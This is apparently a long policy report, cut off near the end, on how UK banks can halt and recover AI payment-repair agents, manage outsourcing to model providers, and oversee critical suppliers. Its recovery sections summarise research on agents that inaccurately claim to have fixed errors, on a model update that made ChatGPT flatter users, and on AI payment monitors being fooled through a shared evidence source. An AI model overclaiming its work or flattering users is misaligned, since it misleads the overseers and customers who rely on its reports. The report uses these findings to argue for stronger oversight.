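An unannounced update from the agent's provider would be a good scenario to add. A bank can rehearse how quickly it notices that its own agent has changed, but it can't rehearse on its own what happens when twenty banks find the same fault in the same week, with all of them trying to recall payments from each other and asking the same provider to restore the old version.

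## Stopping an agent and recovering the service

Engineers can usually restore a service after a server crash by restarting the server or moving its work elsewhere. But stopping an agent that has been sending money to the wrong accounts doesn't recover the money. It also leaves some of the agent's work half done, and new payments will keep arriving with nobody to repair them.

The table compares recovery from the two kinds of failure. In practice the steps overlap, and the bank should start its fallback as soon as the agent stops.

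| Step | Crashed server | Agent that has been acting wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Alarms go off within minutes | The service looks healthy, so the bank has to look for errors |
| Decide | The server has already stopped | Someone must choose to stop a system that mostly works |
| Halt | Nothing is left to halt | Engineers cut off the agent's access |
| Contain | Engineers isolate the server | Staff also find the systems that use the agent's wrong entries |
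| Finish or reverse | Software completes or cancels interrupted transactions by fixed rules | Staff may have to judge each case |
| Reconcile | Staff look for missing or duplicate records | Completed work may be wrong too |
| Run the fallback | A spare server runs the same software | People, simpler software or another model do the work differently |
| Restart | Engineers reboot and test | The fault may come back with the agent |

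### Deciding to stop

If the payment-repair agent in the invented example gets 1% of its repairs wrong, it makes 400 wrong payments a day, but turning it off leaves 36,000 payments a day unrepaired. A manager deciding whether to stop it at three in the morning will be tempted to wait for more evidence, while the agent makes another 17 wrong payments an hour. The bank should therefore name someone who may stop the agent without asking anyone else, as well as setting an error rate that justifies stopping it.

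The bank could compromise by keeping the agent running and having staff approve each repair, but this adds little capacity if checking a repair takes nearly as long as making it. If a repair takes six minutes by hand and a check takes five, staff who can repair 4,000 payments a day could approve only 4,800. It would be better to take the agent off only the work it gets wrong. If every error involves a changed account number, the agent could perhaps keep filling in missing references, but the bank has to understand the fault before it can rely on this.

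### Halting and containing the agent

Many banks may be unable to stop their AI systems quickly. *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026) reports that 42% of banks had no "kill switch" for misbehaving models, based on an October survey of 300 banking executives in 31 countries. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell software to banks, commissioned the survey. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026), published in June, takes the figure in its headline from a study by the information company Wolters Kluwer. The two surveys probably had different kinds of respondents and counted different things, so neither figure is a good estimate for UK banks. Unlike the rules on algorithmic trading, the resilience rules don't require a stop function.

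The stop has to work from outside the agent. Engineers can disable the agent's login, shut down the software that runs its steps, and cancel any tasks it has scheduled or passed to other agents. Telling the agent about its mistake is much less reliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 31% of them, an agent or a checking tool noticed that something was wrong, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the problem returned in another form.

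The study's percentages may not apply to a bank. An AI model did the annotation, no human checked its reliability, and the tasks were programming and question answering in test environments. But the study is good evidence that an agent can change its plan without correcting its mistake.

A stopped agent can also appear to have finished. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs of 58 runs of one system. They found that in 25 runs, the model provider's content filter had cut the system off, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In a payment system, a similar fault could mark an interrupted repair as complete.

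After the halt, the agent's wrong entries can keep causing harm. If it has changed customers' saved payee details, standing orders will use those details the next morning. The bank has to hold affected payments that have not yet left and stop other systems from using the doubtful records. This is another reason to list in advance what the agent can change.

### Half-finished payments

If the agent takes one minute per repair and works at a steady pace all day, about 28 payments will be in progress when the bank cuts off the agent's access. Some will have a new account number but still be in the queue, and staff can restore the original details. Others may have left the bank before the agent could mark them as repaired. The queue will still show those as held, so whoever picks them up next may pay them again.

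Conventional software prevents double payment by attaching a unique reference to each request, so the payment system can ignore a second copy. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model rewrites the request when it tries again, so the new request may differ from the old one and the reference may no longer match. They cite security research in which agents restored from a saved state made a payment twice. The bank should therefore check with the payment system whether the money has gone before anyone tries again. With only 28 payments in doubt, staff can check each one.

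Completed actions are harder to reverse. Software engineers often use the saga pattern, which divides a long job into steps and pairs each with another that offsets it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this to agents by sorting actions, before the agent runs, into those that the firm can offset fully, partly or not at all. Under this scheme, the agent needs explicit authorisation for actions that the firm can't offset.

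In the payments example, the bank can fully undo a change to a payment it still holds. Once the money has gone to a stranger, the bank can ask for it back, but the stranger may have spent it. The bank can't unsend an email telling a customer that her rent has been paid, but it can send a correction.

The order of reversal also matters. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that logs an agent's completed actions, works out which depended on which, and reverses the dependent ones first. If the agent changed a payee's account number and then sent money to it, the bank should start recovering the money before it restores the old number, or at least keep a copy of the new one. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back.

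### Reconciling the records

The DFSA paper describes the goal of operational resilience as "trusted recovery". This means restoring critical operations with confidence in identities, systems, data and transaction records, rather than only getting the service running again. The paper is research, not the regulator's policy, and is mainly about cyber-attacks. But the idea also fits an agent that has gone wrong without an attacker, because in both cases the bank can no longer assume that its records are right.

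For the payments bank, trusted recovery would mean knowing that nobody can still use the agent's login and that the agent's instructions and tools are the approved ones. The bank would also have to confirm that customers' payee details are correct and that its ledger matches what the receiving banks got.

The agent's own account of what it did is a poor basis for this work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 sessions with coding agents, in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of episodes of misaligned behaviour. Their share of all sessions would be lower. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten claims by agents that they had fixed something, and 40% of the claims about code failed. Ten claims from one system can't establish a general rate, but they show why a bank shouldn't close a case only because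 the agent marked it "corrected".

Having another AI model read the logs may not solve the problem. *Hearsay* (2026) tested how well models judge the records agents leave. Every model overestimated the share of evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

The bank needs records that the agent can't write or edit, such as the payment system's own log and confirmations from other banks. It can also have separate software record each action before the action runs, in a form that reveals tampering. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found that this added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is a weak reason for a bank not to do it.

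Good records save a lot of work. After five days of bad repairs, the bank's 50 repair staff would need about 42 working days to check all 200,000 payments for the 2,000 wrong ones. If the log shows that the agent changed the account number in only 8,000 cases, and a sample confirms that all the errors are among them, the staff could find the wrong payments in under two days.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

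Shelby argues that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". Staff who are meant to take over from a failed agent count as a fallback only if the firm employs enough of them, they can still do the work without the AI, and they practise often enough to stay able to. If the firm has let the manual process lapse, Shelby calls the fallback fictional and would treat the agent as having no substitute, even if the firm's register lists one.

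Employing the people is not enough, because skills fade without use. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to deal with failures, for which they no longer get any practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites a recent example from medicine, in which doctors who began using AI routinely in colonoscopies became worse at finding precancerous growths without it.

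Finding a growth on a screen is quite different from correcting a bank code, so a bank can learn little from the size of that decline, though its direction is more informative. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects evidence that continued reliance on AI also reduces vigilance, and warns that newcomers may never learn the work. A bank could therefore lose its fallback through ordinary staff turnover, even if nobody's skills faded. *AI Debris* (2026) points out that switching the agent off won't restore the lost ability, since the firm may by then lack skilled staff and their unwritten knowledge.

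*Managing the Human Fallback* notes that keeping a person involved in work the AI does better builds skill but lowers output in the meantime. For the payments bank, the cost of this practice looks reasonable. If all 50 staff spent one day a month repairing payments by hand, it would take 400 hours a month and cost £12,000 at £30 an hour. They would also learn how many payments they can handle, which the bank needs to know for its plan.

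### Fifty staff and a two-day limit

If the practice days confirm the bank's estimate, each employee repairs 80 payments in an eight-hour day, and the team repairs 4,000, or 10% of the normal volume. The team also has to correct the 2,000 wrong payments. Once staff have identified a wrong payment, they need 30 minutes to contact other banks and pay the right person, so all 2,000 take 1,000 hours. The team has 400 hours a day, so the corrections take two and a half days, during which 100,000 new payments accumulate.

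The earlier scenarios used a 24-hour limit, but even two days would be too short here. The last wronged customers would wait two and a half days after the halt, plus the time before anyone noticed, and the oldest payments in the queue would go more than two days with nobody working on them.

Putting all 50 people on the queue instead would barely help. If they worked through it from the oldest payment onwards, the oldest remaining payment would reach the limit after about 53 hours, compared with 48 hours if nobody worked on the queue.

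The bank would need 500 people to repair every new payment by hand, and another 63 to finish the corrections within two days. It is unlikely to keep that many in reserve. Fixed rules could do much of this work, since they are fast and predictable. But they handle only the faults that someone anticipated, and the bank has to keep them up to date even while the agent is running.

| Share of held payments that fixed rules repair | Staff needed to repair the rest | Staff needed if they also correct 2,000 payments within two days |
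|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 563 |
| 80% | 100 | 163 |
| 90% | 50 | 113 |
| 95% | 25 | 88 |

The bank can manage with fewer people by using the two days it has. Suppose fixed rules repair 90% of the new payments, and better records cut the average correction from 30 minutes to 15. The team could spend the first 30 hours on corrections while 5,000 payments wait. It could then keep pace with new arrivals, and each payment would wait about 30 hours. The 50 existing staff would be enough to meet a two-day limit, but not a 24-hour one.

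Stopping the agent sooner helps even more. If the bank halts it at the 500th wrong payment, the corrections take 250 hours of work, which the team can finish in five hours. Spending on monitoring therefore also reduces the number of staff the bank needs in reserve.

### Using a second model

A second AI model could take over the full volume, which neither people nor fixed rules can do. But the bank has to test it beforehand with the same tools, instructions and kinds of payment, and again whenever either model changes, because a model that is good in general may still misread this bank's records.

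The second model may also share the first one's fault. If the agent went wrong because it had an outdated list of bank codes, another model with the same list will probably make the same mistakes. The same malicious invoice could also mislead a different provider's model. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about using one model to check another. The second model's average accuracy matters less than how often it is wrong on the cases the first one got wrong.

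In Luca Zanolini's study of AI monitors that approve payments, every reliable way of fooling the monitors relied on a source of evidence that they shared. A rule based on the number of independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule based on the number of monitors' votes blocked 7.4% for the same level of safety. This suggests that a bank gains more by giving the second model a separate source of bank codes than by only choosing a different provider.

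Before switching to the second model, the bank can test it in a copy of the system on payments the first agent is known to have gotten wrong. If the second model makes the same mistakes, the bank should use people and fixed rules for those payments.

### Restarting the agent

Engineers often recover a crashed program by restoring its last saved state. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agents would have repeated it.

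The payments bank also has to correct its payment history before it restarts the agent, or even a sound model could pick up wrong account numbers from the 2,000 wrong payments. The bank should give the agent a new login with no more access than the job needs.

The agent can then start with a small share of the work. At one payment in twenty, it would handle 2,000 a day, and if its error rate were still 1%, about 20 of those would be wrong. Checking 300 of the 2,000 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong payment but would take 25 hours, so the bank would need to keep at least some of the team working on the day the agent returns.

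## Outsourcing rules applied to model providers

A bank can stop its own agent, but the model provider decides when to change or withdraw the underlying model. UK and EU rules set out what the bank should find out about such a supplier, what the contract should include and how the bank should prepare to leave. The rules discussed here bind the bank, not the supplier, so the bank is still responsible for the result if it can't get the terms it needs.

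In the UK, the main text for banks and insurers is the PRA's *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (SS2/21). The FCA's rules are similar in substance. EU firms follow Articles 28 to 30 of DORA, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*. A UK banking group with EU subsidiaries may have to satisfy both regimes.

### Whether a hosted model counts as outsourcing

The PRA defines outsourcing as an arrangement in which a supplier performs a process, service or activity that the firm would otherwise perform itself. Firms should also consider whether the supplier will do this on a recurrent or ongoing basis. Buying a product is usually not outsourcing, and the PRA's examples of such purchases include "off-the-shelf" machine learning models and open-source software.

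Suppose the invented bank's payment-repair agent sends each held payment to a model on the provider's computers. The better reading of SS2/21 is that the bank has outsourced part of the work, although the statement doesn't settle the point. The bank's staff used to work out what was wrong with each payment, and the provider's model now does that part of the job 40,000 times a day. The bank could argue that it is only buying software, since it would never have built such a model itself. But the off-the-shelf example seems to describe a copy that the bank installs and controls, whereas a hosted model stays with the provider, receives customer data with every request and can change overnight.

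The PRA expects firms to assess how important every supplier arrangement is, and to apply equally robust controls to equally important ones, whether or not they count as outsourcing. But some binding rules cover only outsourcing, including the requirement for a written agreement. For material outsourcing, a firm must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the supplier cooperates with the PRA and gives the regulator access to its premises. A bank that classed its model as a software purchase would avoid those rules.

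The difference will shrink on 18 March 2027, when the PRA's *Notification of Third-Party Arrangements and Operational Incident Reporting Instrument 2026* (2026) takes effect. Firms will have to notify the PRA of any material arrangement for a product or service, even one they would never have provided themselves, and submit a register of these arrangements every year. The FCA's *Reporting material third party arrangements* describes a matching change for some of the firms it supervises. According to S&W's *The FCA's new material third party regime*, an adviser's guide, this change can cover AI services.

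The revised SS2/21, the PRA's *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (2026), still lists off-the-shelf models as an example of an arrangement that is not outsourcing. It drops the sentence comparing controls for such arrangements with controls for equivalent outsourcing, and asks for controls that suit the arrangement's materiality and risks. The PRA will therefore be told about more model contracts, but firms may have slightly more room to argue about how to control them.

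DORA avoids most of this argument because it applies to ICT (information and communication technology) services, which include digital services that a supplier provides on an ongoing basis. Financial Regulation International's *Preparing for DORA* (2024) explains that these services go beyond work the firm could do itself and include data subscriptions, software delivered over the internet and some licences. A model that a bank calls over the internet easily fits this definition.

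The table applies both regimes to four ways of obtaining a model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so others can run their own copies.

| Arrangement | Outsourcing under SS2/21? | ICT service under DORA? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's agent calls a provider's model over the internet | Probably, if the model does work the bank would otherwise do | Yes |
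| The bank buys a complete service in which the supplier's agent repairs payments | Yes | Yes |
| A vendor's case-management product calls a model in the background | Depends on what the product does for the bank | Yes, with the model provider further down the supply chain |
| The bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers | Probably not | Probably not, unless someone supplies continuing support |

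### When a model contract becomes material

The strictest expectations apply to material arrangements. The PRA generally treats an arrangement as material if its failure could seriously impair the firm's ability to continue providing an important business service. Firms should also consider how hard it would be to replace the supplier, including how much it would cost and how long it would take. DORA applies its strictest contract requirements only to services that support critical or important functions.

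The payment-repair agent's model is clearly material. A tool that summarises internal reports probably isn't, even if it uses the same model under the same contract. The bank therefore has to assess each use of the model separately.

The PRA expects a new assessment when a firm plans to use a service more heavily. Use of an agent can grow without a new contract. The bank might begin with 500 payments a day and move to 40,000 by changing a setting. Its staff can repair only 4,000 a day by hand, so above that volume they can no longer take all the work back.

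Firms should meet the stricter expectations by the time an arrangement becomes material. The bank would therefore have to negotiate audit and exit terms while its use of the agent is still limited, when it is spending the least and has the least bargaining power.

### Checks before signing

Before a firm outsources, the PRA expects it to examine the supplier's finances, expertise, security and subcontractors, and to look for an alternative supplier. The firm should also check that the supplier could handle a sudden rise in demand. The payments bank might ask how many requests the provider guarantees to process on payday, when other banks' agents will be busy too.

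A model provider can answer most of these questions, but the PRA warns that a general record of good performance may not be enough. A bank can learn little from high scores on public coding or mathematics tests about how often a model will misread an account number, so it has to test the model on its own payments.

The bank should notify the PRA before it signs a material contract. The Bank of England explains in its policy on the 2027 rules that notification is not a request for approval, and that the PRA is unlikely to reply unless it wants more information or some action. Silence from the PRA therefore doesn't mean that the contract is good enough.

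If a provider won't agree to terms that let the bank meet its duties, the PRA wants the bank to report this. Such reports could help supervisors see which terms providers commonly refuse, but the bank would still lack the terms it needs. A large bank may be able to negotiate, while a small building society may have to accept the provider's standard terms or go without the model.

### What the contract should cover

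The table lists the main terms that UK and EU rules call for when an important service depends on a supplier. Its last column is a judgement about what is feasible, not a summary of any provider's terms.

| Subject | What the bank needs | What a model provider can deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Measurable targets for quality as well as quantity | Targets for uptime and speed, but probably not an error rate for the bank's own task |
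| Data | Security, agreed locations and deletion on exit | Most of this, provided it does not train models on the bank's data |
| Incidents | Notice of anything that could seriously affect the service | Notice of outages, breaches and version changes, but not of errors that only the bank can see |
| Audit | Access for the bank, its auditors and regulators | Access to records, systems and premises, but not a full explanation of each answer |
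| Subcontractors | Notice of important changes in time to object | A list and advance notice, but perhaps no alternative |
| Termination and exit | Notice periods and help with an orderly departure | Time to leave, but not an identical model elsewhere |

DORA makes many of these terms compulsory. Article 30, which Advisera's *Key contractual provisions* reproduces, requires a single written document that includes the service levels and states whether the supplier may subcontract important work. Every ICT contract, even one for a minor tool, must include a basic set of terms.

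For critical or important functions, the European Union also requires precise performance targets, extensive audit rights and a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing its service while the firm leaves. The transition period would be particularly useful to a bank that needs six weeks to test a replacement model.

A provider could reasonably refuse to promise that no more than one repair in a thousand will be wrong, because the error rate also depends on the bank's instructions, its customer records and its list of bank codes. The provider can more easily promise to keep a particular model version available and unchanged, which lets the bank measure the error rate itself.

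Every held payment contains a customer's details, so the data terms need care. The PRA expects procedures for deleting a firm's data from the supplier's systems after an exit. But if the provider has trained a model on those payments, deleting the stored files won't remove what the model learned from them. The bank should therefore rule out such training when it signs the contract. The bank also needs to know how long the provider keeps requests, and whether it might send them to another country when its usual servers are full.

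Incident notices are harder to get right because the provider and the bank each have only part of the information. A provider knows when it changes a model but usually can't tell that the change has made a bank's agent send money to the wrong accounts. The bank sees the wrong payments but may not know that the provider changed anything. The contract should therefore require the provider to supply a dated record of changes on request.

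The bank will need that record for its own reports. From March 2027, the PRA's definition of an operational incident will include events that damage the integrity of customers' data, so a run of bad repairs could qualify even without an outage. The Bank of England expects a first report within 24 hours of the firm deciding that an incident is serious enough to report. The final details are due within 30 working days of resolving the incident, or 60 if the firm needs longer, for instance because it is waiting for a supplier. If the provider can't explain why its model changed behaviour, the bank might still not know the root cause by then.

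### Auditing a model that nobody can fully explain

The PRA expects audit rights over a material supplier's systems, data, security tests, finances, staff and premises. A model provider could open nearly all of these to inspection. Auditors could check who can alter the model, whether the bank is getting the version it tested, and where its data goes.

Auditors couldn't reliably work out from the model's parameters why it changed one account number, or certify that it would get the next one right, and neither could the provider's own engineers. An audit can therefore show that the provider runs its operation properly while leaving the bank uncertain about the quality of the model's repairs.

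The bank has to fill that gap with its own tests, and it can use its information rights to improve them. It could ask to try a new version before release, see the provider's results on relevant tests, and read about known weaknesses. Those rights would probably be more useful to this bank than a tour of the data centre.

Many firms will rely on a certificate or an independent report instead of visiting the provider. The PRA accepts these as evidence but tells firms not to assume that a certificate is enough by itself. They should check that it covers the systems and controls they care about. For example, a certificate for the provider's network security isn't evidence about the model's error rate.

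Firms seem to know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. In the October survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 77% claimed deep knowledge of their in-house systems, compared with 24% for third-party systems. Firms assessed themselves, so both figures may be too high, but the wide gap still matters, especially because suppliers provide over half of the systems that firms rate as highly material (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

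### Version changes and retirements

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, making it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's pre-release tests had not stopped the update, and the company withdrew it within days. Users noticed the flattery quickly, but a similar change in a payment agent might make it accept a customer's mistaken account number that it would previously have questioned, which is much harder to spot.

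Shelby lists changes by an upstream provider as one cause of silent degradation. In SS2/21, the PRA addresses such degradation, at least in outline, by expecting continuity plans to allow for a material outsourced service whose quality "deteriorates to unacceptable levels". The bank still has to decide what level is unacceptable, and its limit on wrong payments would be a good starting point.

Providers often let customers choose between a fixed version of a model and a name that always points to the latest version. A bank should use a fixed version for an important service so that it can test the next one before switching. In the October survey, a quarter of the 48 firms that answered, or about 12, let important vendor updates take effect automatically, so they can't test an update before it reaches their services. The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about the industry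 as a whole.

A provider can withdraw a fixed version of a model. OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 Preview in February 2025. On 14 April it told developers that on 14 July it would remove the model from its API, the interface through which customers' software calls a model. Customers had some reason to expect a short life because the model was a preview, but OpenAI still set the timetable.

Three months' notice would give the payments bank enough time to test a replacement for one agent, which takes six weeks. But if the bank had 30 agents on the same model and could test only five at a time, it would need 36 weeks, and would have finished only ten agents when the provider retired the model after 13 weeks. The bank should therefore base the notice period in its contract on the time it needs to move all its agents, or spread them across versions that retire at different times.

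The bank may also have to tell the PRA about a new version of the model. The 2027 notification rule covers a significant change to a material arrangement but doesn't define "significant". The Bank of England rejected a request to remove this part of the rule and points firms to examples in the revised SS2/21. A minor security fix probably shouldn't count as significant, but there is a much stronger case for counting a new model that makes different mistakes with customers' money, even if the contract and the price stay the same.

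### Usage policies that can cut a bank off

A provider's usage policy sets out what customers may do with its models, and a customer that breaks it may lose access. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both required human review for some high-stakes decisions, including some in finance and insurance. A bank that removed the human approver from a lending agent could have complied with UK resilience rules and still broken its provider's policy.

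Model providers change their usage policies, so the bank has to check the wording when it signs and whenever it gives an agent more autonomy. It should also use separate accounts for separate services. Otherwise, if a marketing team misuses the model, the provider could suspend access for the whole bank, including the agent that repairs payments.

The PRA expects a material outsourcing contract to set notice periods for termination by either side. Suspending the service can do as much damage as termination. The provider has a good reason to act at once if criminals have stolen the bank's login, but a disagreement about whether an agent needs a human approver is less urgent. The bank could ask the provider to limit immediate suspension to emergencies and, in other cases, to give it a warning, a named contact and time to correct the problem. It should still prepare for an immediate suspension,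 because losing the model would affect customers whether or not the provider was entitled to stop it.

### Models reached through a cloud platform

Many banks have already negotiated contracts with cloud companies, so buying a model through one of those companies can be easier than negotiating a new contract with the model provider. The bank may also get better audit terms and clearer control over where its data goes. But its direct contract is then with the cloud company, and the model provider is a subcontractor whose decisions still affect the agent.

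The PRA says firms should agree to material subcontracting only if the subcontractor grants them, the Bank of England and the PRA equivalent access and audit rights. Firms should also hear about important changes early enough to assess them and object. If a bank uses a model through a cloud company and the model provider retires a version, the bank can object to the cloud company, but the cloud company may be unable to keep that version running.

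Some platforms run a copy of the model on their own computers, while others forward requests to the provider. A platform running its own copy might continue to work through an outage at the provider, but if it forwards requests, the agent depends on both companies being available. The bank should ask which arrangement it has and whether either company alone can suspend its access.

When a bank uses a cloud company both directly and through a software vendor, the PRA allows it to use its direct relationship to assess the resilience of everything it gets from that company. Similarly, a bank with a direct contract for a model could use that contract to ask the provider about other vendors' products that rely on the same model.

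From 2027, the annual register should make some of these chains easier to see. The PRA wants firms to rank the most critical suppliers behind each service, meaning those the service could not continue without. A model provider behind a case-management product could easily be one of them, but the bank can list it only if the vendor tells the bank which model it uses.

### Leaving a model provider

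For each material outsourcing arrangement, the PRA expects an exit plan that covers both a planned exit and a "stressed exit", such as one after a supplier's insolvency. The firm should start the plan before it signs the contract, set measurable goals for cost and time, and test the plan as far as possible. An exit takes longer than switching to a fallback during an incident, so the firm also needs a way to keep the service running until the exit is complete.

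In the October survey, firms had a tested exit plan for only 35% of the cloud relationships they considered critical and hard to replace. Contracts for AI models may differ, but banks have had many more years to prepare for leaving a cloud provider, so they are probably no better prepared to leave a model provider.

An agent becomes tied to a model through its instructions and tools. For example, if the first model tends to drop the zeros at the start of account numbers, the bank's engineers may instruct it to add them back. Another model that already keeps the zeros may follow the same instruction and add extra ones. After a year, the agent's instructions could contain dozens of such corrections, and perhaps nobody will remember why each is there.

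Tools cause similar problems, because models expect tools to be described in different ways and vary in how reliably they choose the right one. If the provider has trained a custom version of its model on the bank's past repairs, the bank can keep its repair records but may have to leave that version behind. A large set of old payments with confirmed answers is the most useful thing the bank can take to a new provider, because it doesn't depend on any model.

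Checking the new agent's work on 3,000 payments, at five minutes each, would take 250 hours and cost £7,500 at £30 an hour. The bank's 50 repair staff could do it in five hours, so labour for one round of checks is a minor obstacle. The bank would spend most of its six weeks rewriting instructions, reconnecting tools and repeating the tests after each correction.

The bank may not have six weeks in a stressed exit. The PRA suggests considering temporary measures such as escrow, in which an independent party holds something the firm may use if the supplier fails. For a hosted model, this would mean depositing the trained parameters. A provider would be reluctant to deposit its most valuable asset, and the bank would still need powerful computers and people to run the model.

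Some outsourcing contracts instead contain step-in rights, which let a customer take over the supplier's work. These suit a supplier that runs a dedicated office for one insurer, but are harder to use with a model provider, which may serve thousands of companies from the same computers. In a 2019 review of insurers' plans for the failure of policy administrators, the PRA praised firms that recognised this difficulty with shared services. It also praised plans to work with other customers of the same supplier, which seems more realistic for banks that share a model.

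### Minimum standards and shared assurance

The Bank of England's February 2026 summary of its AI roundtables mentions minimum standards for third-party AI providers. Useful standards might require providers to offer fixed model versions, give a set period of notice before retiring them, keep a record of changes and supply an independent audit report. These standards would help small firms most, since small firms can't negotiate such terms themselves.

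The PRA can't impose these standards on providers through SS2/21, which is addressed to banks and insurers. Providers would have to adopt them voluntarily, or the authorities would have to use their separate powers over suppliers. A standard could also require too little. If it required three months' notice, a provider might refuse to give nine months to a bank with 30 agents.

The PRA already lets banks pool audits, with several customers examining a supplier together, and notes that this can cost less and disrupt the supplier less. Banks could also build a shared set of test payments.

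Each bank would still have to work out what the findings meant for its own service, as the PRA expects. One bank might use the model to draft letters while another lets it release payments. A fault that the shared tests miss could also reach all twenty banks. It would make sense for the banks to pool the checks on security and version control, which are much the same for every customer, and for each to run its own tests of the agent.

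### Switching layers and open-weight models

Industry bodies put more emphasis on choice. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026) reports that a November 2026 techUK paper examines how greater competition among AI and cloud suppliers could help financial firms grow. Wraight reports that techUK believes sovereignty depends on control and choice. Google Cloud and Microsoft contributed examples to an earlier techUK report, so techUK has some interest in a market-based remedy. Choice also helps only if a bank can actually move its agents to another supplier.

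A switching layer is software that sits between a bank's agents and several models and translates requests into the format each model accepts. If one provider fails, the bank can send requests to another without rebuilding the connection. If two providers are each unavailable for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours, and their outages are independent, both would be down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year.

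The bank wouldn't get all of that improvement, because the layer can fail too. If it were unavailable for 0.1% of the year, it would add almost nine hours of downtime. Nine hours is still much better than 44, but every agent now depends on the layer, which also holds the logins for every provider. The bank also has to maintain two sets of instructions, because the layer can't make a second model follow instructions written for the first.

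Running an open-weight model in-house gives the bank more control. The developer cannot shut down the bank's copy or change it without notice, and customers' data can stay on the bank's computers. The bank should still check the licence for restrictions on use.

In return, the bank takes on work that the provider used to do. It has to secure the model, check that nobody tampered with it before the download, and fix the software around it. The model may also be less capable than the best hosted ones, and it can cost more. At an assumed 3p per repair, a hosted model would cost the payments bank £438,000 a year. If running its own took £300,000 of computing and four engineers at £100,000 each, the bank would pay £700,000, or £262,000 more. Sharing the computers and engineers among several agents would reduce the difference.

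The bank could also use a hosted model every day and keep an open-weight model as its exit option, with instructions and test results ready. That would avoid much of the running cost, but the bank would have to reserve computers in advance, because if it waited until the provider failed, it would be competing with the provider's other customers to rent them.

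## Direct oversight of critical providers

A bank can negotiate a good contract with its model provider and keep a fallback ready, but it can't see how many other banks rely on the same one. UK and EU authorities can now oversee some shared suppliers directly. By early December 2026, neither the UK nor the EU had brought a specialist AI developer under that oversight.

### Why each firm's own plan is not enough

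On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but engineers had to repair many of them by hand. The disruption affected airlines, retailers and banks, and cost the banking sector $1.15 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *U.K. Moves to Tighten Regulation of Financial Sector* (2025).

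The CrowdStrike fault was in software on customers' own machines, but a failure in a cloud data centre exposes banks in much the same way, since one supplier's mistake reaches many of them at once. A bank with a good map of its dependencies would have known that it used CrowdStrike, but not how many of the banks it trades with also did.

Fallbacks can fail for the same reason. Suppose twenty banks use one model provider to repair payments, and all have the same backup provider, which can serve only five of them at once. Each bank tests the switch at a quiet time and passes. When the first provider fails, all twenty switch at once, and the backup can handle only a quarter of their work. No bank has broken a rule, and none could have found the problem by testing on its own.

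In 2021, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that growing reliance on a few cloud providers could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly, according to the Treasury's policy paper *Critical third parties to the finance sector* (2022).

### How the UK regime works

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave the Treasury the power to designate critical third parties. The Treasury may designate a supplier only if failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. It must consider how important the services are to essential activities, and how many and what kinds of firms use them.

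Designation usually begins with a recommendation from one of the regulators. If the Treasury sees merit in it, it writes to the supplier, which starts a three-month stage. The whole process takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*. The Treasury can later remove a designation.

The regulators' rules for these suppliers took effect on 1 January 2025 and apply to each one as soon as it is designated. Supervisory statement SS6/24 explains what the regulators expect, much of which resembles what banks already do. A designated supplier must map the resources behind its critical services, test them against severe scenarios and assess its own compliance. After a serious incident, it must report in stages to the regulators and the affected firms. It must also manage risks from its own suppliers and change its services systematically,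 which would matter a good deal for a company that updates its models every few weeks.

Regulators can gather information, and make and enforce rules for these suppliers. They can also demand a section 166 report, a type of review they already order at banks (Claims Journal, 2024). As a last resort, they can stop a supplier from serving financial firms. That power would be hard to use against a supplier the financial system can't do without, since banning it would cause the disruption the regime is meant to prevent.

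### How DORA differs

Under DORA, the three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets decide which suppliers are critical. One of the three then acts as lead overseer for each critical supplier.

| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The Treasury, usually on a regulator's recommendation | The three European supervisory authorities |
| Main test | Whether disruption could threaten financial stability or confidence | Systemic importance, use in critical functions, and how easily firms could find an alternative |
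| Main tools | Binding rules, information requests, expert reviews and directions | Information requests, investigations, inspections and recommendations |
| Final sanction | Restricting the supplier's services to financial firms | National authorities can make firms suspend or end their use of the supplier |
| Suppliers designated by early December 2026 | 9 | 19 |
| Specialist AI developers among them | None | None |

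The lead overseer's recommendations aren't binding, but a supplier that declines to follow them must explain why. The lead overseer can penalize a supplier for refusing to provide information or allow an inspection, but not for rejecting a recommendation. The penalty can reach 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months. For a company with annual revenue of €36.5 billion, the maximum would be €1 million a day.

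The UK authorities can order a supplier to change how it releases updates, while the lead overseer can only recommend that it do so. In practice the difference may be smaller, because few suppliers would want their customers' supervisors to know they had ignored a recommendation.

### Who has been designated

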